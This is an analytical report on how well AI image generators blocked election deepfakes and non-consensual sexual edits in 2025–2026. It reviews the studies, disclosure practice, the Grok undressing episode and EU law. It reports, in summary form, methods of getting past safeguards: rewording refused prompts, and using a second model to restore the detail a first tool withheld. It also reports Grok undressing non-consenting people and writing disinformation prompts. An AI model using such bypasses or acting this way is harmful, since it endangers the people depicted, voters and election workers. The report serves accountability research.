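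Researchers often don't define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing text models for harmful output and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only 5 developed their own.

For images, the judge should also check whether the picture still matches the original request. Zhang and colleagues describe this similarity as part of a successful bypass, but their published rate measures only whether a risky element is present. A disguised request for a particular robbery could count as a success even if the picture showed only a masked man with a weapon. This could make a method look more useful to an attacker than it is.

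Finally, Choi and colleagues tested gpt-image-1 in November 2025, and OpenAI has since shut it down, so their result can't be used as ChatGPT's current failure rate. Comparisons within one study are safer. Zhang and colleagues tested their five methods with the same prompts, image model and judge, so differences between those methods are more meaningful than the gap between 64% and 86%.

### Disclosure and what companies report

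Researchers who find a bypass usually try to tell the company before they publish, so that it can fix the problem. This practice, called responsible disclosure, depends on the company responding, which doesn't always happen quickly. In May 2026, the British security firm Mindgard sent OpenAI a report about sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT. OpenAI had apparently not answered when Mindgard published its findings in June, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that OpenAI said it had taken action after the BBC contacted it.

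Malwarebytes says that Mindgard's post appeared on June 22, but Capital FM published the story, including OpenAI's response, on June 18. Neither outlet gives a success rate, so the case shows that the pictures could be obtained but not how easily.

Researchers also have to decide how much detail to publish. Other scientists need the prompts and methods to check a result, and companies can use them to test a fix, but the same details can help people who want to make blocked images. Zhang and colleagues give a public web address for their dataset, but promise in their ethics statement to vet its users carefully. Disclosure works best for hosted services, where the company can change the filter for everyone at once. The developer of a downloadable model can release a safer version but can't fix the copies people already have.

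OpenAI reports unsafe-picture rates of 1.09% for its main Images 2.5 model, 1.41% for the other 2.5 version, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither 2.5 version's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. The main model's rate was highest, at 2.86%, for requests involving violent or nonviolent wrongdoing.

OpenAI acknowledges that these figures come from a fixed set of prompts, but a determined user can learn from each refusal and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have about a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could be much lower if the failures are concentrated in a few unusual prompts, or higher if the user adapts. OpenAI doesn't report how the rate changes with repeated attempts.

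OpenAI gives no separate rate for bypass attempts on Images 2.5. It reports on its text models in more detail. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on bypasses in a single message and over several messages. A comparable test for images would need to report the number of attempts, whether the pictures still matched the requests, and how many harmless requests the same safeguards refused.

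## Fake election images before the 2026 US midterms

Ahead of the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, the Brennan Center asked six image generators for fake evidence of election fraud, and all six produced it. Chatbots in the same study rejected false claims about election fraud when researchers raised them in text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and catalogues false claims, got Google's generator to illustrate every claim it tried, and OpenAI's to illustrate 80% of a set about midterm candidates. Two weeks before the vote, OpenAI began turning pictures of election interference into cartoons.

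### The 2024 baseline

The closest earlier test is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and false information. In February 2024 it ran 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election on four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half of the prompts asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, such as under arrest, and the rest asked for scenes of election fraud, intimidation or trouble at polling places. The tools produced a misleading image in 41% of the 160 tests.

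The center published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Tool | Voting prompts | Candidate prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Image Creator | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 28% |
| All four | 47 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 41% |

Three researchers assessed the images. At least two had to agree that an image looked realistic and had no obvious errors, and at least two had to agree that it could mislead people. The image also had to match the prompt's basic intention.

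The 41% failure rate covers both direct and reworded requests. The researchers first sent each prompt as written, then made five attempts with reworded versions and kept the best image. They counted a test as a failure of the safeguards if either round produced a misleading picture. In the first round, ChatGPT Plus generated only two images, neither photorealistic, so all 11 of its failures came after rewording. If each reworded attempt had the same independent chance of producing a misleading picture, 11 failures in 20 tests would mean a chance of about 15% per attempt.

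DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its rate was still fairly low because many of its pictures had visible errors. This protection disappears as models improve and make fewer errors.

Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate picture but not the voting pictures, probably because a filter can look for a politician's name or face, while a false story about voting has no such marker. Some of the voting prompts asked for scenes that also appear in real news photographs, such as hundreds of people queueing to vote. These images mislead only when someone adds a false caption.

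### Text answers and fake evidence

The Brennan Center ran its main study between February and August 2026. Co-author Lawrence Norden described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and gave six chatbots false claims about elections, including claims of rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and fake ballots that appear after the polls close. Every chatbot disputed every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing.

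The answers were less reliable in their details. Half contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. In an example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

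To test whether someone could make fake evidence in bulk, the researchers asked chatbots to write 100 image requests based on common false claims. Most of the chatbots declined. Grok complied, and in one run it replied that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In later runs it wrote the requests without giving that reason.

All the image tools then produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked. Norden said every tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which is too vague to compare with the 41% from 2024.

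The text and picture results differ sharply, but in the text test the chatbots had to judge whether a claim was true, while in the picture test the tools had to make something. The chatbots' text safeguards were weaker too when the researchers asked for help with making deceptive content. All of them gave advice on how to make it convincing, and most refused only when asked for the list of 100 requests. People have also used chatbots to write false news. Ahmed recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write articles by seven imaginary reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets.

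Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between answering questions and producing material. The rest may arise because a chatbot can compare the statement "voting machines are rigged" with court rulings and audits, while a picture of a man at a drop box contains no explicit claim to check. The same picture could illustrate a thriller, a training course for election workers or a false report of fraud.

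The good results in text may also not extend to new claims. Norden expects false claims about elections to repeat familiar themes, which chatbots can answer from years of published corrections. Chatbots have no such corrections to draw on when a specific accusation against a candidate first appears. On October 20, a day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

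### Chatbots as fact-checkers

The researchers also showed the fake pictures to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had generated. Some attributed the fakes to real photographers or linked them to real events.

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires companies to put provenance data, a hidden record of where a picture came from, into the images their tools generate, and to offer the public a free detection tool. But one company's tool doesn't have to read another company's data, so a chatbot can miss the data in a competitor's image. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a follow-up test which found that most chatbots don't look for the data at all. Norden named Gemini as the exception. After the law took effect, it read the data, identified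 AI images better and warned users when the data was inconclusive.

The failure to refuse is more serious because a voter who doubts a picture may ask a chatbot about it and get a confident wrong answer, which is worse than no answer.

### What changed by October

In October the Brennan Center sent its prompts to the six image generators again. Only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first tests, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

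Two services made deception easier:

- Meta AI drew a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to draw in April. Some of the text was garbled.
- Gemini's pictures no longer had the visible watermark that they had carried in the spring.

EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the other generators changed little, and that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and still had an invisible watermark.

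The Meta AI result is weak evidence of a policy change. A service that randomly refused this request half the time would have a 25% chance of refusing in April and complying in October.

ChatGPT's change is better documented because the testers saw the same response across their fraud prompts and OpenAI announced a matching rule. In August 2024, ChatGPT Plus refused to depict ballot-box stuffing because the picture could seem to promote or depict election fraud (Michigan Public, 2024). Under OpenAI's new approach, ChatGPT partly complies with such requests by producing an illustration that a teacher or satirist could use but few people would mistake for a news photograph.

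The loss of Gemini's visible watermark probably matters more for ordinary sharing than for deliberate deception. Anyone trying to deceive could already crop the mark out, as NewsGuard found with an earlier Google model. But many people share pictures without editing them, and the next viewer could have seen from the mark that the image was AI-generated. An invisible watermark can survive cropping or a screenshot, but it helps only people who use a detector.

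### Safeguards that a second model removed

In the first round, the Brennan Center found that ChatGPT's response depended on which version a user selected. The slower version, which works through a request before answering, refused to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered a memo clearly marked as fictional instead and later declined to remove the mark, but the fast version removed it on request.

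In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT Images 2.0 likewise produced far fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode than in standard mode. A model that reasons about a request has more opportunity to recognise its purpose. The fast version was also asked to remove a label from a finished picture, which sounds more innocent than forging a government document.

By October OpenAI had fixed the problem for this request. The fast version drew a cartoon of the memo instead of a convincing document, and the slower one refused.

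The researchers undid other partial refusals by using a different company's product. When they asked Runway, a company best known for AI video, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, its tool drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a substitution that anyone can reverse.

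A refusal by Runway would probably have made little difference, because Gemini also produced convincing fakes and might well have drawn the whole scene from the start. Runway could make the work slightly harder, but whether a user could get the picture depended on whether Gemini would add the ballots. With the Homeland Security memo, by contrast, OpenAI controlled both versions and could fix the problem on its own.

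Counting Runway's picture as either a refusal or a success would not measure how easily someone could restore the missing detail.

### NewsGuard's two tests

NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro shortly after its release in November 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that analysts wrote a short prompt for each of 30 false claims that had spread online in October and November. There were five claims on each of six subjects: health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. Nano Banana Pro produced a convincing picture for all 30 on the first attempt.

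One picture showed people rummaging through a ballot drop box in Pima County, Arizona, supposedly during a city council election. Another showed a news broadcast in which Trump announced the end of all tariffs on China. All nine prompts that involved public figures succeeded. In three cases the model added credible details not in the prompt, such as a real news presenter in a fabricated broadcast.

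A perfect score doesn't prove that the model never refuses. If it complies with a share $p$ of such requests, the chance that it complies with all 30 is

$$p^{30}$$

With $p = 0.884$, that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% range, so the true rate could be as low as about 88%. (The $3/n$ rule of thumb gives 90% because it allows for error in only one direction.) For the five claims about US politics, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 48%. These ranges assume a random sample of claims, but NewsGuard chose claims that a picture could plausibly support.

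The second test, published on October 28, 2026, concerned the midterms directly. OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures that advanced false claims about candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The precision of that figure depends on the number of prompts. If 16 out of 20 prompts produced such pictures, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If 80 out of 100 did, the range would be 71% to 87%.

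An overall rate also can't show whether the generator protected one party's candidates more than the other's. Testing that would require matched prompts that make the same accusation against candidates of both parties.

OpenAI did much better in an older test, in which NewsGuard sent 20 prompts based on false stories to three generators. Grok produced misleading pictures for 16 of the prompts, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2. The two tests used different claims, so the rise from 10% to 80% doesn't precisely measure how far OpenAI loosened its limits. But the difference is large enough that the limits probably did change, and the most obvious cause is OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to allow pictures of adult public figures.

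### Why the two ChatGPT results can both be right

In October 2026 the Brennan Center found that OpenAI had improved, and in the same month NewsGuard found that its generator illustrated most false claims about candidates. The subjects of their prompts explain much of the apparent conflict:

| Test | Subject | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, February 2024 | Voting | Misleading images for 11 of 20 prompts, all after rewording |
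| Center for Countering Digital Hate, February 2024 | Candidates | None for 20 prompts |
| Brennan Center, first round, 2026 | Election fraud | Occasional realistic fakes |
| Brennan Center, October 2026 | Election fraud | Cartoons |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | False claims about candidates | Images for 80% of prompts |

OpenAI described its new rule on October 20 in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Under the rule, a request for a picture that depicts election interference or may discourage voting produces a cartoon. The rule doesn't mention candidates. It would cover a picture of a candidate stuffing a ballot box, but not one of the same candidate taking a bribe from a company.

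On this evidence, OpenAI's protections nearly reversed between February 2024 and October 2026. In February 2024, ChatGPT blocked images of candidates but could sometimes produce realistic voting scenes if the prompt was reworded. By October 2026, it softened voting scenes but often depicted false stories about candidates. The change follows from OpenAI's separate rules for each subject.

Differences in timing or scoring could also contribute. NewsGuard may have sent some of its prompts before OpenAI introduced the cartoon rule. It may also have counted a cartoon as a picture that advances a false claim, while the Brennan Center treated cartoons as an improvement. Sending both sets of prompts to the same version of ChatGPT on the same day, and scoring realism separately, would show how much each one matters.

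### Company rules and the law in 2026

The cartoon rule is one of several election safeguards at OpenAI. The company prohibits using its products to interfere in elections, discourage people from voting or deceive others about the origin of AI content. These bans also apply to cartoons. OpenAI bars campaigns from producing advocacy at scale, including pictures and videos for or against a candidate, and accepts no political advertising. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for work such as translation and internal briefings.

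OpenAI marks pictures with metadata and with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. OpenAI has also previewed a website where people can check whether a picture came from its tools. It acknowledges that these measures are not a complete solution. They can't identify a picture from a generator that adds no marks, and they help only if someone checks.

For text answers, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, and to vote counts from the Associated Press. These measures help users who ask about an election but do not prevent anyone from making fake images.

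Meta's election plan focuses on distribution. According to EconoTimes, the company uses industry signals to label AI material it detects on its platforms and lets users add notes to misleading posts. Labels on Facebook don't affect which image requests Meta AI refuses, and people who see an image elsewhere may not see its label.

The companies have given the testers few detailed replies. Google asked NewsGuard for the pictures from the 2025 test but did not comment after receiving samples. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its study, and Norden told Hendrix that all of them had so far been open to talking. Norden complained that the website for the 2024 Munich accord seemed to have disappeared and that companies no longer reported on their promises.

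Federal law leaves much of the control of fake election images to AI companies. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which targets the distribution of deceptive images rather than their creation, as did the Senate bill OpenAI endorsed in 2024. The act covers deceptive images of federal candidates, an area where NewsGuard found OpenAI's own safeguards weak, but not all fake images about voting.

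### Satire and the effect on voters

Many AI pictures of politicians are jokes. During the 2024 campaign, Fortune (2024) described pictures and videos of Trump riding a cat with an assault rifle, Kamala Harris in communist dress and the two of them embracing. Few viewers could mistake these for news, but a ban on false scenes with politicians would block them too. US law strongly protects political satire.

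The objection applies to some pictures in these tests more than others. A forged government memo rarely needs to look authentic to make a joke. A realistic picture of a candidate is harder to classify, because a picture made as a joke can mislead people once others share it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate traced an AI picture of Trump at a cookout to an account that identified itself as parody only in its profile. Other accounts shared the picture, and it received up to 369,500 views in posts without a fact-check.

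Cartoons are a reasonable compromise for such cases. In OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024), the art historian Ara Merjian discussed a fake picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. People could tell it was fake if they looked closely, but the resemblance still affected them, and Merjian thought a comic drawing would not have caused a scandal. However, a picture can influence people even if they don't take it as evidence. The same article describes vaccine pictures with absurdly large needles, which support the idea that vaccines are dangerous. A cartoon of election workers burning ballots could spread distrust in a similar way.

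Evidence that fake images change votes is lacking. Deepfakes did not play a large role in the 2024 election, according to Columbia Journalism Review. PolitiFact found that AI did not drive two major false stories in the weeks before that vote, including the claim that immigrants were eating pets. People spread such stories with ordinary posts and speeches. If false stories can spread widely without AI images, stricter image generators would prevent only part of the harm.

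*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of research on generative AI and elections, cites a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Such widespread concern is not evidence that fake content affects elections, but it could itself do damage if it leads voters to dismiss genuine photographs.

The 2024 election is an imperfect guide to 2026. The tools produced less realistic images then, and OpenAI's API removed politicians' names from almost every request it accepted. Political use has also grown. By October 11, 2026, advertisers had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads, most of them from Republicans, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). These professional ads are not necessarily deceptive, and their makers may not have used the generators that the Brennan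 Center tested.

By October 26, NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms, 14 of which alleged election fraud. It counted 432 appearances of the claims on 12 platforms, but the count doesn't show how many used AI or how many voters believed the claims.

Fake images could also endanger election workers, even if they don't change the result of an election. In the Brennan Center's surveys, around 30% of election officials report threats, abuse or harassment because of their work, which Norden connects to false claims about elections. Nobody has shown how much AI images add to the problem, but a convincing fake of an election worker destroying ballots could put that person in danger.

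## Undressing people and removing head coverings: Grok and other image editors in 2026

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, most of them women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Estimates of how many sexualised images it published in about ten days range from 1.8 million to 3 million. Users didn't need a bypass, because Grok did what they asked. The episode led to investigations in Europe, Asia and North America and to an EU ban on AI systems that make such pictures. When a newspaper tested ChatGPT and Grok in October 2026, both refused to remove a woman's dress but agreed to remove a hijab.

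### How the edits spread on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Users can also tag Grok's X account under anyone's post to ask it to edit the picture. Requests to undress people this way increased throughout December.

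Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Musk's post may not explain the whole increase, because Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch of the editing feature to December 29.

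Objecting publicly to an altered picture could prompt requests for more. Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) relays a BBC interview with Samantha Smith, who had posted on X about an altered picture of herself. Other users responded by asking Grok to make more.

X then added two limits. The first, on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Those users could still make the same kinds of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

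On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the restriction applied to all users in every country, including paying users. X also promised to stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing where such images are illegal.

### A failure of policy

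Users didn't have to get around a refusal for much of what Grok produced, unlike in the tests of reworded requests. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough and concluded that the system "worked as intended". The published counts don't include a refusal rate because they are based on the pictures Grok posted, not the requests it received.

The companies' rules mostly made users responsible. According to AI Forensics, xAI's terms said that users "own and are responsible for" what Grok makes for them, and X applied its ordinary content rules to AI pictures. On January 3, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

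Such rules take effect only after a picture exists. A social network often has no alternative, since its users supply the content, but Grok made these pictures itself and could have refused. Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to three competitors, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to produce any image.

X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. But a picture of someone in a bikini isn't nudity, and X announced a specific limit on revealing clothing only after two weeks of public anger. xAI could have foreseen the risk, because it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to look for risks that include non-consensual intimate images.

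Weak input filters also contributed. In *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the episode, Bouchaud (2026) took the explicitness of some requests as evidence that input filtering was insufficient. The report also found Nazi and ISIS propaganda among Grok's pictures.

### What the counts measured

Three groups examined large sets of Grok's images on X, each with AI models as judges:

| Source | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Result |
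|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |

The center flagged 12,995 of its 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok made in those 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A random sample of this size has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images.

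Mistakes by the judge matter more. The center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%, as Red Hot Cyber reports. F1 combines the judge's precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{true share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{P}{R}$$

If precision and recall were equal, the errors would cancel out and the true share would be 65%. But an F1 of 95% is also consistent with perfect recall and 90.5% precision, or the reverse, so the true share could be anywhere from 59% to 72%, or 2.7 to 3.3 million images. This range assumes that the score applies to the "sexualised" label and that the judge was equally accurate on the full sample.

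The definition of "sexualized" probably matters most in interpreting the estimate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. An ordinary beach photograph would qualify, and so would Musk's picture of himself. Because the center also didn't look at the prompts, it couldn't separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people, so the 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images.

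The New York Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They describe their estimate as conservative.

Bouchaud's data provide more evidence about consent. About 95% of the messages that tagged Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from people who had not written the original post. These percentages cover all messages to Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for images, so the figures for undressing requests could differ. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, which suggests that most of the people depicted were ordinary users or minor influencers.

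Bouchaud did not sample at random and does not claim that the results apply beyond the data. A hand check of 100 images confirmed the judge's proportions, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Still, in all three counts, sexualised pictures made up a large part of Grok's output on X, from about two-fifths to two-thirds.

### Images of minors and the limits on testing

The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 101 sexualised images of children, 0.5% of its sample, and staff checked each one by hand. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of 23,338 such images, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 based on sampling error alone. On January 15, 29 of the 101 were still available on X.

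Bouchaud reports that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whether or not the images were sexualised. A manual review found 30 sexualised images in this group, or 0.15% of the sample. The gap between 0.15% and 0.5% doesn't show that the problem grew, because the two studies covered different dates and used different definitions. Judging age from a picture is also unreliable near 18.

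Outsiders can't test safeguards against sexual images of children the way they test others. Making or possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a tester whose request succeeded could commit an offence, whatever the motive. The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate such material has an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Who may lawfully run such a test, if anyone, therefore depends on the country.

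Researchers instead count images that users have already made, which can show that safeguards failed but not how often they worked. AI Forensics passed suspected cases to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation with official status under EU law for reporting illegal content.

### Whether the limits held

The limits had a clear effect on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Much of the drop seems to have come before X announced its ban on revealing edits on January 14. X may have added filters before announcing them, or the requests may have changed once only paying users could make them.

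After the announcement, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. Reuters tested Grok twice after the limits were introduced and got fewer sexualised pictures the second time, but couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policy, or whether the difference was due to chance.

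The larger gap was that the new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, which had produced far more explicit pictures than the account on X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. These conversations may not represent typical use of Grok, since the brief doesn't describe them as a random sample.

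### Investigations and removals

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, the British media regulator Ofcom opened one on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks at most. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's powers depended on which Grok product a person had used. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, requires X to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, but AI Forensics points out that in January the law didn't cover Grok's website and app. Apple's and Google's policies prohibit apps of this type, but Engadget reported in January that neither company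 had removed the apps from its store.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require platforms to take down sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. The 50 also include members linked in other ways, such as by a page that displayed their portrait beside a link to an undressing tool.

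### The EU ban on nudification

EU lawmakers agreed in May to ban nudification systems, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

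A provider, such as xAI, breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make this material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant technical modification. The second rule fits the Grok episode, because Grok was a general chatbot and not a dedicated undressing app. This rule also makes the absence of refusals a legal problem for the company, regardless of its terms of use. Safeguards can include safe prompt design and abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

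The law requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and regulators will have to decide how many failures that allows. In October 2026 researchers at White Circle found that users could still get recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nudity. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises the finding.

The ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted an image if it showed someone in swimwear, but a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't clearly show "intimate parts". The law also exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of sexual activity already shown. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från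 i dag* (2026), and these could clarify cases such as transparent clothing.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, and regulators would have to find its owner to enforce it.

On the afternoon of December 2, the first day of the EU's ban, nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. It is too early to judge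 the ban from its first day, but the sites' operators had known since the summer that it was coming.

### A hijab and a dress

In October 2026, the Guardian tested a kind of edit that these limits don't address. The test followed a dispute in France, where Julien Odoul, a far-right member of parliament, had posted an altered photograph of an unknown Muslim woman. The altered version showed her with uncovered hair and a sleeveless top instead of her headscarf and long dress.

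In a test reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, but both refused to remove a dress from a picture of an AI-generated woman. Gemini first refused to remove the hijab, saying it couldn't alter real people's appearance without their consent, but after a different request it produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered. Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't generate images, said it wouldn't make the edit.

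SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) adds that ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit, and removed the turban after the request was reworded. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that all four companies declined to comment to the Guardian.

This is very little evidence. The accounts include no repeated trials, so chance could have affected the results. If a separate coin toss had determined each service's response to each request, both ChatGPT and Grok would have removed the hijab and kept the dress about 6% of the time. The woman wasn't real, so the test can't show what the services would do with a real person's photograph. It also doesn't show that they treat Muslims worse than others, since ChatGPT removed all three religious head coverings.

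The comparison is also weak because removing a dress can leave a person naked, while removing a hijab reveals hair. A closer test would compare removing a hijab with removing a woollen hat, or ask for both the dress and the hijab to be replaced with other clothes. If a service removed the hat and the hijab equally readily, it would be treating a religious garment like any other accessory.

### Skin or consent

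ChatGPT said that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. Grok called removing the hijab a simple change of clothing or hair, and offered to replace the dress with underwear. A chatbot's stated reasons can be unreliable, but these fit the results. They imply that an edit is harmful when it exposes body parts that law and custom usually treat as sexual.

There are practical reasons for that definition. An output filter can look for nudity in a finished picture, but a portrait of a woman without a headscarf looks like any other portrait. Many requests to remove a head covering are also harmless, since someone may want to edit their own photograph or a costume in a film scene, and a filter that blocked them all would add to over-refusal. A rule for religious clothing would require a company to decide which garments count as religious, and a headscarf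 can also be a fashion item or cover hair loss.

The objection is that the amount of skin an edit exposes is a poor measure of harm to the person in the picture. For a woman who covers her hair in public, a stranger's edit that uncovers it can be a serious violation, as ChatGPT wrote later in the same exchange. AI Forensics had made this argument in January, when it criticised laws that focus on sexually explicit pictures and gave the removal of a hijab as an example of what they don't cover.

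SmarterArticles cites a Wired review of 500 Grok images from early January. In about 5% of them, users had Grok remove women's religious or cultural clothing or add it. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 2 percentage points. One picture, in which Grok had removed three women's hijabs and put the women in revealing dresses, received more than 700,000 views.

A rule based on consent would cover both the hijab and the dress without having to decide which garment matters more. OpenAI had such a rule for uploaded photographs in 2025, and ChatGPT's refusals to Reuters cited a similar reason and specifically mentioned changes to clothing. The Guardian's result doesn't contradict that rule, because the woman was invented and there was nobody to give consent. But a service often can't tell whether a photograph shows a real person, let alone whether that person agreed to the edit.

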